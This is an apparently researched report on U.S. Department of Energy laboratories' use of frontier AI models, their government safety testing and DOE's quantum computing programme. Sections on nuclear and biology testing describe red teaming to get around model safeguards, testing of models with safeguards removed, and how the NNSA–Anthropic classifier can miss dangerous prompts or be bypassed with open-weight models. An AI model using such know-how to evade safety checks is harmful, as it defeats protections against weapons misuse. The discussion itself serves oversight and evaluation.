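Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI had already worked together on AI safety when they announced a larger partnership in January 2025. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.

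Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3. NNSA (2025) describes the machine as a shared resource for researchers at its three laboratories.

Most customers send their questions over the internet to a developer's servers. Venado is on a classified network, where this isn't possible, so it needs its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. This gives Los Alamos some protection, because OpenAI can't switch the model off remotely or change it without anyone noticing. But updates are harder, because staff have to bring each new model onto the network through a security check.

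OpenAI had released o3 only four months before Los Alamos announced its use on Venado. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have named a newer model on the machine since. If Venado still runs o3, weapons scientists are using a much weaker model there than anyone can now get with an ordinary subscription.

### Trial sessions and the agreements of December 2025

In early 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying frontier models on problems from their own fields. They judged the answers and gave developers structured feedback, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). The session gave the developers useful market research and let the laboratories try the models for free, but it couldn't show whether the models made research faster, because nobody solved the same problems without them.

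Livermore went further, opening Claude to its whole staff of as many as 10,000 people after a pilot and a March event for thousands of its scientists, FedScoop reported. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* presents this as an example for other laboratories.

The memoranda that DOE signed with 24 organisations in December 2025 added less than their announcements suggested. OpenAI's memorandum covers sharing information and discussing later agreements, with fusion as one possible subject. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" on energy, biology and scientific productivity, but its page lists what the company "seeks to provide" and refers to "potential future arrangements". Google DeepMind made a more concrete offer, giving all 17 laboratories access to its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise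 hypotheses, and promising more of its scientific tools in 2026.

A year later, the practical result is mostly access to models. DOE staff use a set of AI tools called Joulix, and researchers on the Genesis Mission can use commercial models through its shared platform. The companies don't appear to have published any contracts resulting from the memoranda.

| Developer | Main use at DOE | Where the model runs | Latest known status |
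|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning models for NNSA's laboratories | Venado, on a classified network | Running o3 in August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Joulix | Outside cloud | DOE was adding it in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | General use at Livermore; coding pilots at Livermore, Idaho and Pacific Northwest; Joulix | Outside cloud | In use in July 2026 |
| Google | Joulix and scientific tools | Outside cloud | Gemini available in July 2026 |
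| xAI | None in Joulix | – | DOE had no plans to add its Grok model in July 2026 |

The entries for July come from FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. In that article, Dawn Zimmer, DOE's chief information officer, said she chose models based on what employees wanted. Contractors employ most laboratory staff, so a laboratory may offer models that Joulix doesn't.

### The dispute over Anthropic

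On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that can keep its products out of government systems.

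The order could have disrupted several laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore and Berkeley Lab among Claude's users. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from its main catalogue. According to an NNSA spokesperson cited in Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

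DOE never had to finish the phase-out because a court paused it with a preliminary injunction. In July, three laboratories were still testing Claude for coding. Zimmer told FedScoop that "everybody wants it" and that DOE was "grandfathered in" because it had bought Claude in 2024.

The courts have since ruled differently on the two designations, which were made under different laws. In late August a district judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work.

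DOE isn't part of the Defense Department, so that ruling doesn't directly stop a laboratory from using Claude for battery research. But the laboratories also do paid projects for the military, and they may have to keep Claude out of those. Other civilian agencies have kept buying it. *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July.

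A separate government action did make models unavailable. In June the government, citing national security, put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for every customer, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The Commerce Department cleared the way for their return about two and a half weeks later, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Any laboratory project that relied on either model would have had to stop or switch to another model.

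The disputes therefore changed how DOE buys models more than which models it permits. FedScoop traces DOE's decision to offer more models to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which exposed the danger of relying on one supplier. The disputes also strengthen the case for open-weight models like those Argonne runs itself.

### AI agents at the laboratories

In December 2026, Darío Gil said that DOE was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network of them (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). In November, he had described a similar idea to Zhang as an "Internet of Science", which sounds much like the finished version of the Genesis Mission's shared platform.

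The projects DOE has described publicly are small and separate. At SLAC, a Stanford-run laboratory in California, researchers use a team of agents to look for better ways to recover minerals from used batteries. They want to run fewer physical experiments, according to GovCIO Media's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation*. Berkeley Lab leads FORUM-AI, a four-year project to build open-source agents that plan materials research, carry it out and revise the plan as results arrive. Lab Manager puts its budget at $10 million, or $2.5 million a year for several institutions.

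Some AI agents will control equipment. The DOE Office of Science's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments* lists awards to Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest for OPAL, a shared platform for automated biology laboratories. Brookhaven has an award to study humanoid robots for scientific work.

An AI agent that operates laboratory instruments can ruin a sample, break an instrument or hurt a person if it sends a bad command. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) doesn't appear to have published rules specifically for such agents. *Department of Energy Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) sets a general framework for secure use, with standards of integrity, transparency and accountability. The Genesis Mission's platform checks each user's identity, but an authorized user can still give an agent poor instructions.

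Engineers can put limits in several places, including the connection between the model and the instrument. Anthropic has offered to build such connections for DOE using the Model Context Protocol standard. A small program gives the model a list of commands, such as "measure sample 12", and passes each request to the instrument's control software. If the list has no command for opening a valve, the agent can't open the valve through that program. The program can also reject a temperature above a fixed limit, record every request, or wait for a scientist's approval.

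The instrument's own safety equipment matters more. At an X-ray source, a physical interlock cuts off the beam if someone opens the experimental room's door, whatever the software is doing, and an agent can't override it. The hardest cases are commands that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as adding two permitted chemicals that react violently. A list of allowed commands won't catch these, so either a chemist has to check the plan or the software has to block dangerous combinations.

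### How laboratories test for dangerous knowledge

The government began testing AI models for nuclear risks in April 2024, when NNSA and Anthropic started assessing Claude. In October 2024, President Biden directed DOE and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Specialists ask a model questions ranging from textbook physics to sensitive subjects. Some also try to get around its safeguards, which is known as red teaming. The specialists then judge whether the answers are correct and whether they would help someone more than a library or search engine would. They work in a secure environment because even the questions can reveal which parts of a weapon are hard to make.

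A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so developers often give government testers versions with fewer safeguards or none (NIST, 2026). Testers can use the public version to measure how well the safeguards work, and the unguarded one to measure what would be at risk if they failed.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA couldn't give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic couldn't give NNSA its users' conversations, so NNSA first had to find a way to develop the classifier without exchanging either.

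According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons work from questions about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough to share the list with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then tested it on artificial prompts generated from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process. The test had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

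| Measure | Result on artificial prompts |
|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts detected | 94.8% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0% |
| All prompts labelled correctly | 96.2% |

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, so all of its errors were dangerous prompts that it missed. Those errors made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were dangerous and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the dangerous ones.

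Eighty attempts are too few to prove that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were nearly 4%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. This matters because almost everyone who asks an AI model about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If 100,000 conversations touched on the subject and ten were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would leave reviewers to pick out nine or ten real cases from about 1,000 false alarms.

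Anthropic got some false alarms when it began using the classifier on a portion of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, for example, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations and analyses them together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This result is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately suspicious prompts, and someone with a real plan would probably be more careful.

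The published scores may also slightly overstate how well the classifier works, because Anthropic and NNSA kept improving it between rounds of testing. Anthropic doesn't mention testing it on a separate set of prompts that its engineers had never seen.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. If Claude never learned any nuclear secrets, she argues, the classifier has nothing to protect and the project is "security theater". Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a secret it has never seen, but a capable model might work out useful details from published physics, and a classifier can flag a suspicious user even if the model's answers are useless. NNSA's red team presumably knows how much Claude could help, but without its findings, outsiders can't tell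 how much risk the classifier removes.

The design is also limited to services that a developer controls. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier.

### Biology tests at Los Alamos

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, so knowledge is only one obstacle to building them. In biology, a lack of laboratory skill may be a bigger part of what stops a dangerous person, and a written exam can't measure that skill. Someone may know every step of a procedure and still fail because they can't recognize a contaminated culture.

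In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a plan to test models that can handle images and speech as well as text. People would do harmless tasks, such as growing cells, with a model's help. If the model helped beginners succeed, it might also help them with dangerous work that needs similar skills. Researchers could assess that risk without anyone handling a dangerous organism.

OpenAI says the work should give more realistic measurements than text-only tests. The partners don't appear to have published detailed results. Recruiting volunteers for such studies, training them in safety and watching them work can take months, and by then the developer may have released a better model.

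### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Developers' main contact for government testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Formerly the AI Safety Institute, it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

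CAISI can draw on weapons scientists from elsewhere in government, so it doesn't need its own. NIST says that experts from across government work with it through the TRAINS Taskforce, and that the latest agreements allow tests in classified environments. The taskforce included DOE and ten of the national laboratories when it began in 2024. That year, DOE also signed a memorandum with the Commerce Department that describes DOE's ability to test AI for national security threats (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024).

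Companies help to write some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (Alder, 2026) reports that it was Scale's first from a partnership with the centre, now abbreviated to CAISSI. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. That is a reason for government chemists to check DualChem, though it doesn't mean the test is bad.

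### Is this independent oversight?

The government has the most control over the choice of nuclear tests. NNSA wrote the warning signs for the classifier, and no company could have told it what to leave out. But Anthropic generated most of the test prompts and decided how much of Claude's traffic to monitor. OpenAI and Los Alamos designed the biology tests together. In each case the developer also decides whether to take part.

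The developer and the testers see the results, and other agencies may, but the public usually gets only a short summary from the company. Some secrecy is necessary because a full report on a model's nuclear mistakes would reveal the right answers. Secrecy about the general rules for testing is harder to justify. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or the measures it uses. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's important outputs on faith in institutions when there could be evidence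 to check.

It is also unclear what happens after a bad test result. NIST says the CAISI agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could apparently release a model despite a worrying report. The government does have stronger powers, and in June export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the Commerce Department can use those powers without a laboratory's test results, and it doesn't have to publish its evidence.

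NNSA tests Claude for nuclear risks, while staff at Livermore, which NNSA oversees, use Claude every day. This dependence could bias the tests, but the conflict of interest is smaller than it looks because Congress funds NNSA, NNSA's experts have strong reasons to protect nuclear secrets, and DOE could replace Claude with Gemini or an OpenAI model. The pressure is probably greater on senior officials. The Genesis Mission relies on companies' pledges, and Gil told Wilkinson that partnerships are important because money is limited. An official in that position might not want to announce that a partner's model had failed a safety test.

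The dispute with Anthropic raised the opposite worry, that the government might treat a company too harshly. A developer that gives officials a model without safeguards has to trust them not to use the test results against it in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic was in court with the government for much of 2026, and neither the company nor NNSA appears to have said whether the nuclear tests continued.

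For now, the arrangement is closer to expert advice than to oversight. DOE could make it more credible without revealing secrets. It could publish which models NNSA has tested, whether each test came before or after release, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. It could also have a second laboratory that has no contract with the developer repeat a sample of the tests.

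## Quantum computing at the laboratories

DOE wants a quantum computer that can do useful science by 2028, and in June 2026 it made this goal part of the Genesis Mission. Quantum computers make far more errors than conventional ones, so the machine will have to correct them as it runs. This requires a fast conventional computer beside it, which is one reason the laboratories are connecting quantum processors to GPUs. Companies have made error correction work on a small scale, but IBM's longest reported calculation is more than 200 times shorter than DOE's target.

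### Qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit (quantum bit) is a physical object with two states, such as two energy levels of an atom or a superconducting circuit, and it can be in a combination of both. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination and determine the chance of getting 0 or 1 when the qubit is measured. Measuring the qubit destroys the combination.

Each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes needed for a full description, so 46 qubits take 2^46 amplitudes, or about 70 trillion. Storing these would nearly fill the GPU memory of Lux. Electrons in molecules and materials follow the same quantum rules as qubits, so quantum computers should be good at simulating them. NERSC estimates that at least half of its workload is in fields that quantum computers could help, mainly materials science, chemistry and particle physics. Quantum computers could take over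 a smaller share than that, because many calculations in those fields don't suit them.

The state of a hundred qubits has 2^100 amplitudes, but measuring the qubits gives only 100 bits, so a quantum computer can't solve a problem simply by trying every answer at once. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that only for certain kinds of problem.

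### Noise and error correction

Heat, stray fields and slightly inaccurate control pulses disturb qubits. Today's machines make roughly one error every few hundred to few thousand operations, according to *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026). At that rate, a calculation with a million operations would almost certainly fail.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This doesn't work for qubits, because it is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, and reading the state destroys it. Error-correcting codes instead spread the state of one "logical" qubit over several physical qubits and check only whether neighbouring qubits agree.

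If three qubits should all have the same value, the computer can check whether the first matches the second and whether the second matches the third. If the first pair differs and the second pair matches, the first qubit has probably flipped. These checks locate the error without revealing the stored value. Qubits can also have phase errors, which change the relationship between the two amplitudes, so a full code needs a second set of checks.

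### The surface code

The best-studied code, the surface code, puts the qubits on a square grid where each one interacts only with its neighbours. The code's distance, *d*, is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without being detected. A code of distance *d* has *d*² data qubits, which hold the state, and *d*² − 1 measurement qubits, which check for errors, for a total of 2*d*² − 1.

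The logical error rate in each round of checks is approximately

A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate, *p*_th is the threshold (around 1% for the surface code) and *A* is a constant that depends on the hardware. With *A* = 0.1, *p*/*p*_th = 0.1 and *d* = 11, the logical error rate is 0.1 × 0.1^6, or 10^-7, and each logical qubit takes 241 physical ones. Above the threshold, a larger code makes things worse, because the extra qubits add more errors than the checks can catch.

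Below the threshold, increasing the distance by 2 divides the error rate by *p*_th/*p*. Google measured this factor as 2.14 on its Willow chip in 2024. *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report* (Grassellino, 2026), a presentation by DOE's scientific advisers, reports that a Harvard team later got the same value on a very different machine, which uses 448 atoms held by lasers. Both machines are therefore below the threshold, but not by much.

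A calculation with hundreds of millions of operations needs an error rate of about 10^-9. The table shows how many physical qubits the surface code would need to reach that rate, again with *A* = 0.1.

| *p*/*p*_th | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 100 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 449 | 44,900 |
| 0.47 (a factor of 2.14) | 49 | 4,801 | 480,100 |

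Better qubits therefore reduce the machine's size by a factor of ten. Quantinuum, which uses charged atoms as qubits, reported in 2025 that two-qubit operations on its 98-qubit Helios machine fail about 0.08% of the time. That is around a tenth of the threshold, although Helios is much slower than a superconducting chip.

Better error-correcting codes also reduce the number of physical qubits needed. Grassellino describes an IBM design that protects 12 logical qubits with 288 physical ones, where the surface code would need about 3,000. The design is hard to manufacture because each qubit must connect to six others, some of them far away on the chip.

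The best measured logical error rates are still far too high. Willow's largest code, at distance 7, had an error in about 0.14% of its cycles, or one in 700. That is more than a million times higher than 10^-9.

### One correction cycle

Superconducting qubits go through about one correction cycle every microsecond (a millionth of a second):

1. Control electronics send microwave pulses that link each measurement qubit to the data qubits around it, and then read the measurement qubits.
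2. The electronics turn each signal into a 0 or a 1. A change since the last cycle suggests an error nearby.
3. A program called a decoder, running on conventional hardware, examines the changes over several cycles and works out which errors most likely caused them.
4. The control system usually just records the correction and allows for it when it interprets later measurements, so it rarely has to touch the qubit itself.

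The difficulty is handling the data quickly enough, not the amount of it. A logical qubit of distance 11 produces 120 bits per cycle, so 100 such qubits produce about 12 gigabits a second, a small fraction of what one of Lux's GPUs can receive over the network.

Every useful algorithm includes some operations that are hard for an error-correcting code and need specially prepared extra qubits. The step after a hard operation depends on the decoder's output, so the computer has to wait for it. If the decoder takes two microseconds to process each one-microsecond cycle, data pile up during the wait, so each wait is about twice as long as the last. After 20 hard operations, the wait is about a million times as long as the first.

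A decoder that keeps pace but returns results late causes a milder problem. A delay of 63 microseconds, for example, would add only 6.3 seconds to a calculation with 100,000 hard operations in a row. But the qubits would need protection for those 6.3 seconds, which is nearly 6 million extra cycles. At an error rate of 10^-7 per cycle, 100 logical qubits would have about 57 errors while waiting. Slow decoding therefore requires larger codes.

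### How fast decoders are

Several companies have published decoder speeds. Riverlane is a British error-correction company. AlphaQubit 2 is a neural network from Google DeepMind. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Decoder | Published | Hardware | Code | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for Willow | December 2024 | Conventional workstation | Surface code, distance 5 | Keeps up with 1.1-microsecond cycles; answers take 63 microseconds |
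| Riverlane | 2025 | FPGA | Surface code, 881 qubits | Under 1 microsecond per cycle |
| IBM | November 2025 | AMD FPGA | The newer, more compact type | Under 0.48 microseconds |
| Quantinuum | 2025 | Nvidia GPU | A compact code on Helios | 67 microseconds, against a limit of about 2,000 |
| AlphaQubit 2 | December 2025 | Commercial AI chips | Surface code, up to distance 11 | Under 1 microsecond per cycle |

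The Google and Quantinuum figures come from decoders connected to working quantum computers, while the others come mainly from tests on simulated or recorded errors. Decoding speed for a few logical qubits no longer looks like the main obstacle, but nobody has yet shown a decoder handling 100 of them through a long calculation.

FPGAs respond faster than GPUs, because moving data into and out of a GPU takes a few microseconds. GPUs are better at running large neural networks and processing many sets of measurements at once. GPUs suit atom-based machines, whose cycles take much longer. They can also work with superconducting chips if the decoder starts on each batch of cycles while the next is arriving.

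AI decoders are attractive because they can be more accurate than conventional ones. The first version of AlphaQubit made 30% fewer errors than a fast conventional decoder on data from one of Google's older chips, but it was too slow to use in real time. A more accurate decoder allows the same calculation to run with a smaller error-correcting code, so a few extra GPUs could replace many qubits.

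Researchers also use GPUs before anyone builds a quantum computer, to compare error-correcting codes by simulating huge numbers of errors and decoding them all. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an algorithm for this work called TCBP-JOBS, which it advertised as up to 13,000 times faster than existing methods. Rojas reports an example in which the time fell from 12 weeks to 45 minutes, a speedup of about 2,700 times. Neither figure measures how quickly a decoder can respond to a running quantum computer.

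### Other work for the conventional computer

A quantum computer needs a conventional one to translate programs into control pulses, adjust the pulses as the qubits drift, and process the results. In many current experiments, the conventional computer also performs most of the scientific computation.

One team used two 156-qubit IBM processors with the Japanese supercomputers Fugaku and Miyabi-G to calculate the electronic structure of two proteins, each with a drug-like molecule attached. The larger system had 12,600 atoms, more than 40 times the previous size according to Grassellino's presentation. The team split each protein into fragments, used the quantum processors to sample possible arrangements of electrons, and reconstructed the rest on the supercomputers. The calculation doesn't show that the quantum processors were necessary, because chemists also use fragment methods on ordinary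 supercomputers to study large proteins.

### The five research centres

DOE has funded five National Quantum Information Science Research Centers since 2020. Each is a partnership of laboratories, universities and companies.

| Centre | Lead laboratory | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Co-design Center for Quantum Advantage (C2QA) | Brookhaven | Better materials and designs for superconducting qubits |
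| Q-NEXT | Argonne | Links between quantum devices |
| Quantum Systems Accelerator | Berkeley Lab | Machines based on atoms, ions and superconducting circuits |
| Quantum Science Center | Oak Ridge | Combining quantum computers with supercomputers |
| Superconducting Quantum Materials and Systems Center | Fermilab | Superconducting devices that hold their state for longer |

In November 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) renewed all five of its quantum research centres. *Energy Department Announces $625 Million to Advance the Next Phase* gives the total as $625 million for up to five years, which averages $25 million a year per centre over the full period. Only $125 million came from the 2025 budget, and the rest depends on Congress. DOE also promised $625 million when it set up the centres, so the renewal is worth roughly a fifth less after inflation.

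### Quantum machines the laboratories can use

The laboratories mostly rent quantum computers. Oak Ridge buys time on machines from several companies and offers it to outside researchers, much as it offers time on Frontier. NERSC works with QuEra, a Boston company whose Aquila machine uses neutral atoms, according to Ball's *NERSC Quantum Report Projects Progress for Science*. StorageReview's *IBM Genesis Mission Award Pairs $50M in Quantum Access* reports that IBM plans to give DOE's laboratories and their partners up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years.

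Some laboratories have their own quantum computers. Oak Ridge ordered a 20-qubit computer from the Finnish company IQM in 2025, and Sandia and Berkeley Lab run small test machines they built themselves. A conventional computer can easily simulate 20 qubits, so the laboratories use these machines to learn how to operate quantum hardware, not to do calculations that Frontier can't.

Researchers interviewed by DOE's advisers complained that a rented quantum computer is often a "black box". A scientist can submit a program but can't see the control signals or change how the machine corrects errors. Companies have reason to protect their designs, but these restrictions make error-correction research hard.

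### NVQLink and the error-correction platforms

In October 2025, Nvidia announced NVQLink, an open design for connecting a quantum computer's control electronics to GPUs. Nvidia advertises a round-trip latency of less than four microseconds. Oak Ridge, Berkeley Lab, Fermilab and Sandia were among the laboratories that supported the design. A common connection would let a laboratory replace its quantum processor without rebuilding everything around it, though it would also make Nvidia's GPUs the obvious choice for the conventional computing.

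AMD has a similar project with IBM and Oak Ridge's Quantum Science Center. On 5 November 2026, they launched a platform for testing error correction. IBM (2026) says the platform puts IBM quantum computers, including the 120-qubit Nighthawk, beside an Oak Ridge system called Umbra, which has the same type of AMD GPU as Lux. Researchers can use the platform to compare how many qubits and how much time and conventional computing each error-correction method needs.

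The equipment is probably not in Tennessee. IBM made the announcement from Poughkeepsie, New York, where it has a quantum data centre, and said the platform "will connect" to Oak Ridge's computing facility.

Nighthawk is also small for this purpose. By the formula above, a distance-7 surface code takes 97 qubits, so the chip can hold at most one such logical qubit. The platform can test decoders and small codes, but it can't show how they would behave on the machine DOE wants.

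Eleven days later IBM joined Nvidia and Fermilab in announcing a second platform, which will connect Nighthawk and other IBM machines to Nvidia's DGX B200 servers. Rojas describes the platform as planned and lists calculations in particle and nuclear physics as its first applications. With two platforms, IBM avoids depending on one GPU maker, and DOE can compare the designs.

### What Quantum Genesis requires

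President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026, and the Department of Energy (DOE) launched Quantum Genesis the next day (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Launches ‘Quantum Genesis’ Initiative*). DOE's *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World’s First Scientifically* (2026) lists three parts of the initiative: a competition to build a quantum computer, a user facility where scientists can apply for time on several kinds of quantum computer, and research on applications.

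DOE lowered the minimum size of the quantum computer it wanted over the summer. In May, its request for information covered a machine with 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026). At the June launch, the figure was "the low hundreds". When the competition opened in September, the minimum was 100, with extra money for 150 and 200. Darío Gil said DOE had received "very ample feedback", so companies may have told it that 150 by 2028 was too many.

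The number of operations is less clear. Bracken (2026) reports in *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race* that DOE wants a machine that can perform "hundreds of millions" of fault-tolerant operations. IBM gives the target as 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. Both figures can be right if a program performs a few thousand easy operations for each hard one.

### A prize instead of a purchase

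DOE's Q Competition pays companies for reaching milestones, and only domestic firms can win, according to *Energy launches quantum computer development competition* (Graham, 2026). This differs from how Oak Ridge acquired Discovery, because DOE isn't ordering a quantum computer.

| Part | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Up to $1.5 million per applicant | Early milestones and a credible plan for a larger machine |
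| Second phase | $100 million, shared | Demonstrating at least 100 logical qubits |
| Two bonus pools | Up to $50 million, apparently each | Reaching 150 and 200 logical qubits |
| Testbed, funded separately | $45 million | A laboratory team that measures what the machines can do |

The competition's total is $215 million. If each bonus pool is worth $50 million, that leaves $15 million for the first phase, enough for ten full awards.

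This method protects DOE from repeating the problem it had with the Aurora supercomputer, for which Argonne chose a design years before Intel could make it. If nobody reaches 100 logical qubits, DOE keeps the $100 million. DOE also doesn't have to choose a technology now, a step its advisers considered premature.

The prizes are too small to pay for the machines. If three companies shared the main pool equally, each would get about $33 million, while PsiQuantum, an American developer, raised $1 billion from investors in 2025. The competition is more likely to influence what companies demonstrate, and to whom, than whether they can afford to build. DOE's advisers warned that their full plan would need more money than DOE has, and Congress hasn't funded the department's AI and quantum office.

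DOE doesn't appear to have published a list of entrants. The most likely entrants are American companies already in a separate programme at DARPA, the military's research agency. In October, *DARPA QBI Stage C* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had advanced to the programme's final stage. Diraq is Australian, so it may not qualify as a domestic firm for DOE's prizes.

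The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also has a $350 million quantum computing effort, meant to complement DOE's, according to Evertiq's *Department of War announces $350M in quantum computing initiatives* (2026). NNSA has its own plan for a quantum computer that could help maintain nuclear weapons.

### Is 2028 realistic?

These are the main targets from company roadmaps published in 2024 and 2025:

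| Company | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra | 100 logical qubits | 2026 |
| IonQ | 1,600 logical qubits | 2028 |
| IBM | 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations | 2029 |
| Quantinuum | Hundreds of logical qubits | 2029 |

The table doesn't reliably show who is ahead, because logical qubits differ in their error rates. One with an error rate of 10^-3 and one with 10^-9 both count, but only the second could be used in a long calculation. DOE's prize for 100 logical qubits of the quality it wants implies that no one, including QuEra, has them yet.

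IBM's experiments have used up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. That is close to the number of qubits DOE wants, but DOE wants about 230 times as many hard operations. IBM's logical qubits are also probably much weaker than those DOE has in mind, because on a chip the size of Nighthawk each would have fewer than two physical qubits, which leaves very little redundancy. IBM probably detected errors and discarded the runs that contained them. That works for short calculations, but in a long one almost every run would contain an error.

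DARPA's target is 2033, five years after DOE's target of 2028. The two aren't directly comparable, since DARPA is asking whether a quantum computer can be worth more than it costs to run, while DOE's machine only has to do meaningful science. Still, the later date suggests that quantum computers would need years more work to pay for themselves, even after a successful demonstration in 2028.

It is also unclear how DOE will judge "meaningful science". In October it named eight scientific problems for this purpose, but it published no benchmarks for them (Ivezic 2026, *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*). A company could reach 100 logical qubits and then argue about whether its calculation was useful. An opinion article in FedScoop recommends independent testing and reproduced results. The $45 million testbed could provide both, if DOE lets its staff publish bad results as well as good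 ones. Independence is especially important because Gil ran IBM's research division before joining DOE, and IBM is likely to compete.

DOE's advisers were more cautious about the user facility than the June announcement was. They wrote that the milestones might "possibly" be met in 2028, and that DOE should open a facility only when the machines are reliable and there is compelling work for users. They left open whether to start with the first useful machine or wait for a larger one. Waiting seems sensible, because hardware is changing so fast that a machine bought in 2028 could be obsolete before most scientists had learned to program it.

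The national quantum strategy was also out of date. In March, GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that updating it could help the US keep its lead. In June, Energy Secretary Chris Wright got the job of helping with the update, according to FedScoop.

By December 2026 DOE had opened the competition, chosen its scientific problems and invited laboratories to apply for the testbed. It doesn't appear to have announced any awards. A company could plausibly demonstrate 100 logical qubits by the end of 2028, since the error-correcting codes work and several firms are trying different hardware. Outside scientists probably won't have a machine they can use routinely for long calculations by then, and IBM's own target date for one is 2029.

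### Quantum computing and AI

For now, AI helps quantum computing much more than quantum computing helps AI. Besides decoding, researchers use AI to design codes and tune control pulses. Harvard leads a $12 million DOE project that will use AI to design error correction around particular applications, according to QuEra Computing (2026), a partner. Intelligence Community News' *BlueQubit and partners secure Genesis Mission grants* reports that another group, which includes Microsoft, Argonne and Sandia, has $1.5 million in Genesis Mission grants to reduce the number of physical qubits and the decoding delay. Both projects are too new to have results.

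Quantum computers can't yet train or run a useful language model, and the machine DOE wants for 2028 couldn't either. Just loading a small model with 8 billion parameters would generally take billions of operations, and DOE is asking for a machine that can perform hundreds of millions in total. Output is also limited, because each run gives only about one bit per logical qubit.

Speed is also a problem. If a logical operation on a quantum computer took ten microseconds, Lux could do 200 trillion FP8 operations in that time. To be faster overall, a quantum algorithm would have to use far fewer steps than a conventional one. Researchers have proposed such algorithms for machine learning, but several have since been matched by improved conventional algorithms.

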